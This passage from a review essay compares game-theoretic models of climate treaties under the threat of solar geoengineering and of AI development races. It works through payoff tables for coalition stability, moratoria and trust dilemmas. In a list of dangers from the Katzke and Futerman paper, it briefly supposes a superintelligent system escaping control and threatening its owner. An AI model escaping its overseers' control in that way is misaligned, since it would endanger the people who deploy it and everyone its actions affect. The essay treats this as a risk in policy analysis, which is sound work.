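| Extra cuts prevent deployment | Extra cuts still prevent it | none |
| Ordinary cuts prevent deployment | Extra cuts prevent it | usually none |
| Extra cuts prevent deployment | Deployment happens | can be large, even universal |
| Ordinary cuts prevent deployment | Deployment happens | can be large, even universal |

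A large coalition can be stable only if a departure would lead to deployment and the damage lies within a certain range. If the remaining members would make extra cuts instead, a country that leaves benefits from those cuts without contributing to them.

The range was almost impossible to satisfy in the illustration above, because deployment did harm but left every country with the same reasons to cut emissions. In Finus and Furini's model, cooling partly replaces cuts. They also restrict b to values between 1/n and 1/(n − 1). They describe this as just a normalization, but it means that a country that expects deployment makes at most 1/n of the cuts it would otherwise make. With ten countries, at least 90 percent of the cuts disappear. A leaver loses the benefit of those cuts and also suffers the collateral damage, which makes the threat much stronger.

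The ten-country game can also illustrate this. This example uses the lower end of the range, where countries that expect deployment cut nothing, and assumes that preventing deployment takes total cuts of 110. If deployment happens, each country gets 110 − D on average, where D is the average collateral damage per country. To prevent it, the members must supply all 110 units of cuts themselves.

| Average damage (D) | Stable coalition | Cuts per member | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider |
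|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 60.5 | none that prevents deployment | 0 | 110 − D | 110 − D |
| 60.5 to 74.7 | 10 | 11 | 49.5 | – |
| 74.7 to 94.5 | 9 | 12.2 | 35.3 | 110 |
| 94.5 to 123.5 | 8 | 13.8 | 15.5 | 110 |

Suppose D is 70. If one of the ten members leaves, the other nine can prevent deployment and get 35.3 each, or allow it and get 40 each. They allow it, so the leaver also gets 40. Since it would have got 49.5 by staying, nobody leaves. Now suppose D is 80. Deployment would leave the nine with only 30 each, so they make the extra cuts needed to prevent it. The leaver then gets 110, so the universal agreement is not stable. The coalition of nine is stable, because if another member left, the remaining eight would allow deployment.

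Greater damage therefore makes the stable coalition smaller once D exceeds 74.7. Finus and Furini also find in general that larger agreements need smaller damages, because members must believe that a departure would lead to deployment. Deployment also can't be catastrophic. At a D of 70, it leaves each country with 40, which is worse than the universal agreement but far better than the 9.5 each got in the original game with no treaty and no geoengineering.

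### Moving first

In Millard-Ball's model, members choose their cuts before outsiders do. This order matters when a country can prevent deployment by adding to its own cuts, but Finus and Furini dropped it because they believed it made no difference.

The universal agreement had failed in the case where D is 80. If one country leaves in that case, the other nine can publicly commit to cuts of 10.8 each, which leaves the total 12.6 short of 110. The leaver can accept deployment, which costs it 80 on average, or fill the gap, which costs it no more. It fills the gap and gets 30, so it would have done better to stay. The nine get 51.5 each, more than the 49.5 they had under the universal agreement, so they benefit from carrying out this punishment.

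The upper limit on the damage then disappears, because a country that fears deployment more will fill a larger gap in emission cuts. This supports Millard-Ball's original conclusion, but it holds only if the nine cannot change their minds. If the leaver refused to act and deployment were imminent, the nine would want to make the missing cuts themselves, and a leaver that expected this would wait. Governments can usually add to their emission cuts later, so it is hard to see how the nine could make a commitment not to do so believable.

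### Playing repeatedly

Finus and Furini also study a repeated game, in which countries have joined a universal agreement and may cheat on it. As in Lehmann's game, the others discover a cheat after one period and then stop cooperating for good. If C is a country's payoff from cooperating, F its payoff while it cheats and P its payoff during the punishment, it complies as long as it gives the next period a weight of at least

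(F − C)/(F − P)

relative to the present one. In the original ten-country game, C is 50, F is 90.5 and P is 9.5, which gives a required weight of one half. Finus and Furini obtain one half as well when countries either never deploy because ordinary cuts are enough or always deploy. When cheating would lead to deployment, the required weight falls as the collateral damage rises, and it can fall to zero.

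Here too, the threat works only if the damage is not too large, but the limit is much higher. The punishment is now the collapse of the whole treaty, so the threat fails only if a single country would rather act alone to prevent deployment than suffer the damage from it. In the example above, that requires a D of 6,050, compared with 74.7 in the membership game.

The effects go in the same direction in both games, which Finus and Furini take as a sign that their conclusions are robust. However, the wider range in the repeated game depends on a punishment that every country would want to call off. When D is 70, each of the ten countries would get 40 during the punishment and 49.5 if they restarted the treaty. Finus and Furini acknowledge that stricter tests of credibility exist.

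### The country that expects to deploy

The average results in these models combine very unequal outcomes for individual countries. In the example with a D of 70, the country that deploys gets 1,100, and each of the other nine gets −78. The average is 40, so a country with a one-in-ten chance of being the deployer prefers the certain 49.5 from the treaty. If it believed its chance was above about 11 percent, it would expect to do better by leaving.

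Finus and Furini test a version in which all countries deploy at once, which removes chance, and their general conclusions still hold. But all countries still face the same mix of gain and harm. A country with its own aircraft and a strong wish for cooling would expect most of the gain and little of the harm, so the threat of deployment would give it no reason to stay in the agreement.

### When countries want different amounts of cooling

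McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues (2024), in *International Climate Agreements under the Threat of Solar Geoengineering*, model a treaty that covers only emissions, so members and outsiders alike remain free to deploy geoengineering. Countries benefit equally from emission cuts but want different amounts of cooling. Each country wants γ units of cooling for every unit by which total cuts fall short of the level that would be best for the world without geoengineering, where γ is between 0 and 1 and varies by country. A country gains v from each unit of cooling up to the amount it wants and loses φ from each unit beyond that. As in Weitzman's model, the country that wants the most cooling, whose γ is γmax, sets the level for everyone.

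A country acting alone makes cuts of

b/(cn) − vγ/c + φ(γmax − γ)/c.

The first term is the amount a country would cut emissions if geoengineering did not exist. A term is then subtracted because cooling partly replaces cuts. The last term is added because a country that cuts more reduces the amount of cooling the free-driver wants, and with it the harm from excessive cooling. McEvoy and colleagues call this the *anti-driver incentive*.

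The free-driver has no such incentive, so it always cuts less than it would without geoengineering. Another country cuts more if its γ is less than φ/(v + φ) times the free-driver's. This fraction is three quarters if too much cooling does three times as much harm as too little, as Weitzman suggested. Total cuts rise if the average γ is below the same fraction of γmax. In this model, geoengineering can therefore reduce total cuts (moral hazard) or increase them.

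The anti-driver incentive also gives countries a reason to be in the treaty, because members together cut emissions more than they would separately, which further reduces the free-driver's cooling. It competes with the free-rider incentive, which is what a country saves by leaving and cutting less. When all countries want the same amount of cooling, the anti-driver incentive is zero and the largest stable coalition has three members, as it would without geoengineering.

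McEvoy and colleagues apply the model to the five regional groups of the United Nations. They assume that regions more vulnerable to climate change want more cooling, which makes the African group the free-driver. Only pairs of regions form stable agreements. The table shows the pair that does best for the world, which is always the Western European and Eastern European groups. The last row gives the same calculation for a pair in a world without geoengineering.

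| Harm of a unit too much, compared with the benefit of a wanted unit | Stable pairs | Total cuts | Cooling | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 9 | 1.21 | 2.57 | 1.70 |
| three times | 5 | 1.49 | 2.38 | 1.24 |
| nine times | 2 | 2.33 | 1.81 | 0.26 |
| no geoengineering | – | 1.40 | 0 | 1.18 |

As the harm from too much cooling rises, the pair cuts emissions more and the free-driver cools less, but the world is much worse off because even the reduced cooling does great damage. Larger emission cuts are therefore poor evidence that the threat has helped. By McEvoy and colleagues' measure, the stable agreements in these examples achieve only 14 to 25 percent of the possible improvement over no agreement.

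Treating the most vulnerable countries as the free-driver is also questionable, because they could hardly keep up the cooling if major powers opposed it. McEvoy and colleagues suggest that the mere possibility of deployment would give these countries more influence in climate negotiations. That would require other countries to believe that the vulnerable countries could go through with deployment.

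The pairs are little evidence that geoengineering shrinks coalitions from three members to two. Under McEvoy and colleagues' stability condition, a coalition of three holds only if each member's cuts, when all three act separately, are at least a third of the total. This requires all three to be exactly alike, and if they differ at all, the least willing member leaves. A pair can differ somewhat and still hold, as long as the less willing country's separate cuts are at least 71 percent of the other's.

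The model allows a larger coalition in one extreme case. Four countries want little cooling, a fifth (the free-driver) wants a lot, and each unit of cooling beyond what a country wants does almost fifteen times as much harm as a wanted unit does good. The four fear deployment so much that they cut emissions enough to prevent it, even without a treaty. A coalition of the four passes both stability tests but changes nothing, because they would make the same cuts outside it. The free-driver gets a payoff of 0.993 by staying out and would get only 0.5 in a universal agreement. McEvoy and colleagues prove that a free-driver always leaves the universal agreement if the remaining countries would then prevent deployment.

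In the working paper of the same name, McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues (2023) concluded that a strong enough anti-driver incentive could increase both the membership of stable agreements and the cuts they achieve. The published article rightly makes a more cautious claim, because its only large coalition achieves nothing.

McEvoy and colleagues expect that adding a promise not to deploy would make free-riding worse, since a party outside the agreement could keep its cuts low and also remain free to deploy.

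### If only powerful coalitions can deploy

In their regional simulations, Pezzoli and colleagues combine emission cuts with a power requirement like the one in Ricke and colleagues' model. Finus and Furini object to that model's requirement because it rules out a free-driver by assumption. If outsiders can't deploy, they have nothing to threaten the members with, and a say over the cooling becomes a benefit of membership.

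The ten-country game suggests how this could affect a coalition's size. A country gains 31.5 by leaving the universal agreement, so it will stay if its say over the cooling is worth at least that much to it. However, a larger coalition cuts emissions more, which reduces the need for cooling and makes a say over it less valuable.

The members would also have a reason to admit others because, unlike in Ricke and colleagues' model, a newcomer brings emission cuts. A tenth member's cuts raise each existing member's payoff from 41.5 to 50, so the nine would admit it unless its influence over the cooling lowered each one's payoff by more than 8.5. A rule that lets members turn applicants away should matter less when the coalition also cuts emissions, except for applicants who want a very different temperature.

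### Where the models disagree

In Finus and Furini's game, deployment is a punishment for leaving. The members could prevent it but choose not to when a country has left, so the threat is credible only if they would really stand by. McEvoy and colleagues' free-driver deploys because it wants the cooling, so its threat is credible without the members' help. But it deploys whether or not anyone has left, and the others can only reduce the amount. The threat gives them a reason to cut emissions, but it punishes a departure only to the extent that the departure leads to more cooling.

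This is why the models give different results for greater collateral damage. In Millard-Ball's model, it makes a universal agreement more stable. In Finus and Furini's model, it does so only up to the point where the remaining members would step in. In the model by McEvoy and colleagues, it leads to larger cuts but hardly ever to a larger coalition.

The models also disagree because they make different assumptions about who suffers the damage. Finus and Furini consider the assumption of identical countries the most obvious limitation of their model, since real countries differ in how they see the benefits and dangers of geoengineering. Fear of deployment can keep all countries in the agreement when they expect the same harm, but a free-driver whose deployment would harm only other countries has no reason to join them, and the countries that fear the harm were unlikely to deploy anyway.

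## One-shot models of a development race between two rivals

In a race to develop very capable AI, the winner gains an advantage over the others, unlike in solar geoengineering. Hurrying also raises the risk of a disaster that would harm everyone, including the winner. Most models of this race concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which could do most work that now requires human thinking, or *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), which would far exceed human ability.

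In the simplest models, two rivals each choose once, at the same time, whether to race or hold back. An agreement to hold back is stable if each side does best by holding back when the other does.

### Trading safety for speed

Much of this work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so greater caution slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals.

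Suppose there are n teams and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(en), so each team chooses that level of safety, or full safety if μ/(en) is above 1.

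The same report has formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams, they give these probabilities of disaster:

| Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and so does a wider range of capability, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, every row of the table shows the race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capability, because teams take risks when they know they are weak or know that a rival is close behind.

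In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study how information about rivals' capabilities affects states developing a dangerous military technology. They find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but have more reason to hurry when they learn they are close. They also note that public knowledge of capabilities prevents a state from cutting corners in the mistaken belief that it is behind. Inspections under a restraint agreement would reveal this kind of information, so they could make a race more dangerous if the agreement later collapsed.

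Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more *decisive*, meaning that a small lead makes a big difference to the chance of winning.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory by more than 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a team fears losing as much as it fears a disaster, so it has little reason to hold back. Later models drop this limit, and the results depend heavily on whether a model includes it.

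### A model of a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on ASI would be in the interest of each of two states. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Their model has four variables:

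- the *capability gap* (Δ), which is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard and is 0 for equal rivals
- the *winner's advantage* (W), which runs from 0 to 1, so that a state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does
- the *cost of disaster* (C), which both states suffer if the winner loses control of its ASI, and which can be greater than the prize of 1
- the *uncertainty* (σ), which determines how loosely the capability gap predicts the winner.

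A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, while one that races has a safety level of 0.85, meaning a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins. The 15 percent figure is a rough judgment that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

If state i chooses safety sᵢ and its rival chooses sⱼ, state i expects

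P(win) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(lose) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

Only the winner's safety level counts. When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead, σ is the uncertainty, and exp(x) is 2.718 to the power of x. Racing against a rival that pauses has the same effect as an extra lead of 0.15, the amount of safety given up. For one of two equal rivals, this raises the chance of winning from 50 to 68 percent when the uncertainty is 0.2, and to 82 percent when it is 0.1.

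The following payoffs are for equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with an uncertainty of 0.2.

| Cost of disaster (C) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Both race | Pause while the rival races | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.27 | both race |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.17 | both pause, or both race |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.07 | both pause |

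The game is a prisoner's dilemma in the top row and a trust dilemma in the middle row. In the bottom row, a state pauses no matter what its rival does.

Two thresholds separate these cases. At the *cooperation threshold*, pausing becomes the best answer to a rival that pauses. At the *unilateral threshold*, it becomes the best answer even to a rival that races. If L is a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, s is the safety level of a racer and B is (1 − s)/σ, then the thresholds are

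cooperation: C = W(1 − exp(−B))L/(1 − s) − 1

unilateral: C = sW(exp(B) − 1)L/(1 − s) − 1.

For equal rivals, L is one half.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 1.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

Each row describes a trust dilemma between its two thresholds. With an uncertainty of 0.1, it remains stable for both sides to race even if the loss from a disaster would be eight times the value of the prize. An agreement would also be stable there, but only if each side trusted the other enough to start.

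The trust needed falls quickly as the harm from a disaster, C, rises. In the row with W = 1 and an uncertainty of 0.2, when C is 1 a state has to be about 70 percent sure that its rival will pause, but only about 30 percent sure when C is 1.5.

In Roussel and colleagues' formula, σ controls how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. They describe σ as doubt about whether anyone can build ASI at all, but this does not quite fit the formula, because one of the two states always wins. Low uncertainty therefore means a decisive race, and on this reading their result agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that decisive races are more dangerous.

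### When one side is ahead

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible results into four "worlds". In *preemption*, both states race. In *trust*, two outcomes are stable, one where both pause and one where both race. In *safe harmony*, both pause. In *subversion*, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, so this world can't occur between equal rivals.

Suppose the frontrunner leads by 0.2, with W at 1 and uncertainty at 0.2. If both states pause, the frontrunner wins 73 percent of the time. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 27 to 44 percent by racing alone.

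| Cost of disaster (C) | Frontrunner | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.70 | races | races |
| 0.70 to 1.57 | pauses | races |
| above 1.57 | pauses | pauses |

The frontrunner has less to gain from cutting corners, so it stops racing at a lower loss from disaster (C) than the laggard does. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches 1.57, about twice the threshold for equal rivals. At this gap there is no trust dilemma, because the frontrunner pauses when C is above 0.70, whatever the laggard does. When C is between 0.70 and 1.57, the obstacle to an agreement is that the laggard prefers to race, and better verification would not change that preference.

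The laggard acts because it has less to lose by gambling. Unlike a free-driver, it doesn't have to want the step more than the other side does, and both states may value winning equally.

### Stopping or going slowly

In this model, if both states pause, one of them still develops ASI safely and collects the prize, so a "moratorium" is closer to an agreement to go slowly than to a ban. When W is 1, two equal rivals that keep to the moratorium each accept a 50% chance of ending up completely subordinate to the other.

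A complete ban would be harder to keep than an agreement to go slowly. Suppose that pausing means stopping work altogether, and that a world without ASI is worth 0.5 to each state, midway between winning and losing. A state that races alone is then certain to win and gets 0.85 − 0.15C. If its rival pauses, a state does best by pausing too only when C is at least 2.33, compared with 0.76 for going slowly.

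Holding back would also never be the best response to a rival that races. The risk of disaster is 15 percent whether one state races or both do, so a state that stops only gives up its chance of winning. In the original version, a careful state that wins against a reckless one prevents the disaster, and the unilateral threshold exists only because of this possibility.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which the rivals choose when to deploy AGI. A disaster would harm both equally, so the size of the harm doesn't affect the comparison between going first and going second. A bigger disaster therefore doesn't deter a party that assumes its rival will race. But this result is little help in predicting whether two parties that are both holding back would start racing.

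### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, uses a simpler model in which either game is possible. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, the added risk lowers both countries' expected payoffs by c. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

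The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust dilemma if the left side is smaller than c. The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, before counting the risk. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, this gain is 2.

| Expected cost of disaster (c) | Both at baseline | Accelerate alone | Both accelerate | Baseline alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
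| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | trust dilemma |

In both rows, a country whose rival accelerates gains 2 by accelerating too. This holds however high c is, because the rival's acceleration already imposes all of c. So this model has no unilateral threshold, and both countries accelerating is always stable.

Abraham and colleagues say that whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the United States and China assess the risk, and that both need to make the same assessment. Despite the report's title, they do not try to show that the race is one.

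Other models produce a prisoner's dilemma by leaving out the shared risk. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines each side's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so slowing down for safety makes a side less secure. The paper's stated reason is that domination by a rival is an immediate danger, while the danger from AI itself is more distant. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes make the outcome worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate.

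Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to ASI is a trust dilemma, and they do so from the racers' own premises. People who want the United States to race assume that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these premises for the sake of argument and draw three dangers from them:

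- A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres before the project was finished.
- A system able to defeat a great power's military would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. It would probably give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, which is also when control is hardest.
- Whoever controlled the system would have enormous power at home, which could end liberal democracy in the country that won.

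If these dangers are serious, a state would prefer a world without ASI to building it alone. The payoffs printed in the paper do not match this argument. They give 2 to a lone cooperator and 0 to a lone defector, which would make cooperation best whatever the other side did. Swapping the two numbers produces the trust dilemma that the text describes.

### The payoff that decides it

In both readings, a mutual race is worse than mutual restraint. They differ only in whether a party prefers winning alone to mutual restraint.

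Katzke and Futerman's premises nearly guarantee their conclusion in favor of restraint. A state that cares only about survival is already safe if nobody builds ASI, so victory adds nothing, and any risk of disaster makes restraint better. A state that also wants to dominate its rivals may prefer victory to restraint. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, calling for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" with AI, which sounds like more than a wish to survive.

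*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, gives a formula for where the ranking changes. It assigns zero to a world in which nobody builds ASI and assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. If a disaster is r times as bad as winning is good, restraint becomes the best response to a rival's restraint once the probability of disaster reaches 1/(1 + r). This is 50 percent when r is 1, 10 percent when r is 9 and 1 percent when r is 99. If the risk is 15 percent, r has to reach about 5.7 for restraint to be the best response, which is the same condition as the C of 2.33 for a real ban, on a different scale.

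The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose, because a party cannot lose to a rival that holds back. Fear of losing explains why a party might race when it distrusts its rival, but it is no reason to break an agreement that the rival is keeping.

The post treats an r of 9 as conservative because a disaster could mean human extinction. A commenter objected that the individual decision-makers might see the prize differently. If ASI could cure ageing, building it quickly might determine whether they themselves live or die. Katzke and Futerman's third danger raises a similar doubt, because the concentration of power that would harm a country's citizens might appeal to the few who expected to hold that power.

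### What evidence each side has

Abraham and colleagues argue that the prize is large, citing an estimate that AI could be worth between 17.1 and 25.6 trillion dollars a year and signs that people are acting as if they were in a race. For example, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged its AI staff to work 60 hours a week. But the estimate is a worldwide total, while the model depends on the difference in value between coming first and coming second. That difference could be small if the technology spreads quickly, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that coming second might even be better.

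Both sides also race in a trust dilemma when they distrust each other, so racing doesn't show which of the two games they are playing either. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in a large enough market, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stopped.

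On the other side, the forum post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the probability of disaster at 10 percent or more, and that most heads of the leading Western AI companies signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Roussel and colleagues add evidence from opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, and the government safety institutes founded since. They infer that the perceived harm from losing control is rising.

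This is reasonable evidence that influential people take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence about their preferences. A government can believe in a 10 percent risk and still prefer a 90 percent chance of supremacy to a world without ASI. Polls about extinction also mix up how likely people think a disaster is with how bad they think it would be, which are separate quantities in the model.

Even so, the trust-dilemma reading seems more plausible for any party that believes the risk is 10 percent or more and considers extinction many times worse than victory is good. The prisoner's-dilemma reading fits a party that thinks the risk is small, and one such party is enough to ruin an agreement. In the RAND example, suppose one country believes c is 3 and the other believes it is 1. The second accelerates whatever the first does, and the first, if it knows this, accelerates too.

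The amount of trust needed in a trust dilemma depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. With their payoffs corrected, a state needs to be only 11 percent sure that its rival will hold back. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of its own ASI and regards a Chinese ASI as just as disastrous as losing control. Although the danger makes restraint attractive, the fear of being left behind means that the United States would hold back only if it was at least 90 percent sure that China would do the same.

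### What one move and two players leave out

In a one-shot game, neither state can respond to a breakout. A state therefore cannot deter cheating by threatening to race if it catches its rival, so these models may underrate an agreement with good monitoring. They also leave out any payoffs a state receives before the race ends.

Abraham and colleagues include these earnings in a second model. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, each country receives a return on its ordinary AI work. If each country keeps to one pace throughout and the baseline pace earns higher returns before AGI arrives, mutual restraint can be stable even in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma. In the first row of the RAND example, accelerating alone is worth 1 more than mutual restraint. With a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, an extra return of 0.11 per round from staying at the baseline is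 enough to offset this. The slower pace may not earn higher returns, however, since faster progress usually brings in revenue sooner.

Limiting the choice to racing or pausing also leaves out most of what negotiators could offer. A joint-development agreement, for instance, would lower the winner's advantage, W. In Roussel and colleagues' model with an uncertainty of 0.1, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the cooperation threshold from 1.59 to 0.81. The parties cannot change W in the model, but real parties could do so by agreeing to share the results.

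The race in these models also ends when one side wins. Roussel and colleagues point out that the loser might carry on and build a dangerous system of its own, so the winner's caution would no longer be enough to prevent a disaster.

Finally, a model with two rivals leaves out third parties. If a third party could also race, the two rivals would have to decide whether an agreement it hadn't joined was worth keeping. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams with a capability range of 2, full enmity and no information about capabilities choose complete safety, while five teams in the same position run a 60 percent risk of disaster.

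## How large a coalition can be when several parties can race

An agreement between two rivals must include both, but when five parties can race, some can agree while the others carry on, so the size of the coalition matters again. That size depends largely on how the coalition affects the parties outside it, a distinction that Currarini (2002), in *Stable Organizations with Externalities*, credits to the economist Sang-Seung Yi.

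Outsiders benefit from a restraint agreement because they face a lower risk of disaster and fewer competitors. Parties therefore have a reason to stay out and free-ride, as in the pollution treaty, where the stable coalition was three in ten. A joint-development agreement harms outsiders because they have to compete with everything its members know, so they want to join, but the members may not let them.

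### Agreements that outsiders want to join

Yi (1998), in *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains*, models firms that share research or equipment but still compete for customers. In his simplest example, taken from Francis Bloch, each new member of a joint venture lowers every member's unit cost by 1. The table applies his formula to ten firms in a market where the highest price anyone would pay is 100 above the firms' basic unit cost. Firms outside the venture work alone.

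| Firms in the venture | Profit of a member | Profit of an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 84.3 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 81.0 |
| 4 | 123.0 | 65.5 |
| 6 | 131.2 | 41.7 |
| 8 | 123.0 | 16.7 |
| 9 | 113.1 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | – |

This is nearly the opposite of the pollution treaty. Outsiders do worse as the coalition grows, and the last outsider raises its profit from 7 to 100 by joining. If the venture must accept every applicant, all ten firms join, and Yi proves that the same happens in his general model.

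The members would prefer a smaller venture. When nine firms admit the tenth, each member's costs fall by 1 but the newcomer's fall by 9, which turns a weak competitor into an equal one. With these numbers, members do best when six of the ten firms join.

The firms left out can respond by forming their own venture. *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division* (Bloch, 1996) describes a procedure that takes this into account. One party proposes a coalition, and it forms if everyone named accepts. A party that refuses makes the next proposal. Once a coalition has formed, nobody can join or leave it. For the ten firms, this procedure produces one venture of eight, whose members earn 119.0 each, and one of two, whose members earn 24.1 each.

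The two excluded firms might offer to pay for admission. Together they would gain 151.8 from joining, but the eight members would lose 152.1, so the two could not quite compensate them. With more demand in the market, the offer would succeed. Yi argues more generally that payments don't reliably solve the problem, because the all-inclusive venture produces the most and so drives down prices. Consumers gain from the lower prices but have no part in the bargaining. Exclusive coalitions in solar geoengineering similarly resisted payments.

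All this assumes that the members can keep their knowledge to themselves. Yi (1998), in *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers*, studies research coalitions whose results leak to outsiders. Outsiders can then free-ride again, and a coalition of everyone is rarely stable, whether or not the members can turn applicants away. A joint AI project would therefore attract members only if it guarded its results fairly well, but its members would then also have a reason to keep rivals out.

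Some proposals require certain states to join. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines conditions for ending a restraint agreement, one of which is the creation of a single global development project. Competing developers claim they would like to go more slowly but can't risk being overtaken, and a common project would remove that fear. The paper also points out that if the restraint agreement can't end until a particular state joins the project, that state gains considerable influence over how long the restraint lasts. A state that preferred restraint could prolong it by staying out.

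### What the others do after a departure

A party thinking of leaving also has to guess whether the rest will stay together. If the coalition benefits outsiders, a party gains most by leaving when the others stay together. If the coalition harms outsiders, a party gains most by leaving when the others split up, because it then faces no strong group.

Currarini concludes that when a coalition benefits outsiders, its members should have as few links with one another as possible, so that any member who leaves breaks up the group and has nothing to free-ride on. When a coalition harms outsiders, every member should have links with every other, so that the group survives a departure. This implies that a restraint agreement should be fragile and a joint project robust. Fragility is an odd recommendation for a treaty on a dangerous technology, because a fragile agreement can also collapse by accident.

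Marini (2009), in *Games of Coalition and Network Formation*, gives an example of three firms that can merge to keep prices high. With payoffs scaled to whole numbers, each firm gets 12 if all three merge. A firm that leaves gets 16 if the other two stay together and 9 if they separate. Those two would get 8 each by staying together and 9 each by separating, so they would separate, and a firm that foresees this does not leave. In the pollution treaty, by contrast, the remaining nine countries preferred to keep cooperating.

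Races resemble Marini's example more than the pollution treaty in this respect. Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran (2002), in *When does universal peace prevail?*, study contests in which parties spend effort to win a prize. A group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, and the winning group divides the prize equally. If everybody belongs to one group, they share the prize without wasting any effort on a fight. For five parties and a prize of 100, their model gives these payoffs to a party that considers leaving:

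| What happens | The party's payoff |
|---|---|
| It stays in the universal agreement | 20 |
| It leaves and the other four split up | 12 |
| It leaves and the four stay together, each choosing its own effort | 37.5 |
| It leaves and the four stay together and coordinate their effort | 22.2 |

The figure of 37.5 is high because the four free-ride on one another. Each would receive only a quarter of the prize, so each makes a quarter of the leaver's effort. Together they only match the leaver, which therefore wins half the time. If the four coordinated, the leaver would lose most of its advantage. In a related contest over policy, Bloch and colleagues find that a party with extreme preferences gains by leaving if the others choose their efforts separately, but not if they coordinate.

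If the four don't coordinate, each gets 11.7 by staying together and 12 by splitting up, so a collapse is credible. When Bloch and colleagues apply the sequential procedure to contests over a prize, universal peace is the only outcome. The journal version (Sanchez-Pages, Bloch and Soubeyran, 2006) has the same result.

The result is encouraging for races, but the procedure binds every party to the coalition it joins. This excludes the main worry about an agreement on AI, which is that a party could sign and then prepare a breakout. The contest also cannot end in disaster, so the only harm from fighting is wasted effort.

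### A race with five parties

The following example, which does not come from the literature, adds a shared disaster and lets parties leave. Five equal parties can sign a restraint agreement or race. Each party that races adds 4 percentage points to the risk of a disaster, which would leave everyone with nothing. If there is no disaster, every party gets 1 − W and the winner gets a further W, the winner's advantage. Only racers can win once somebody races, and each of them has the same chance. With m racers, the expected payoffs are

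racer: (1 − 0.04m)(1 − W + W/m)

party that restrains: (1 − 0.04m)(1 − W).

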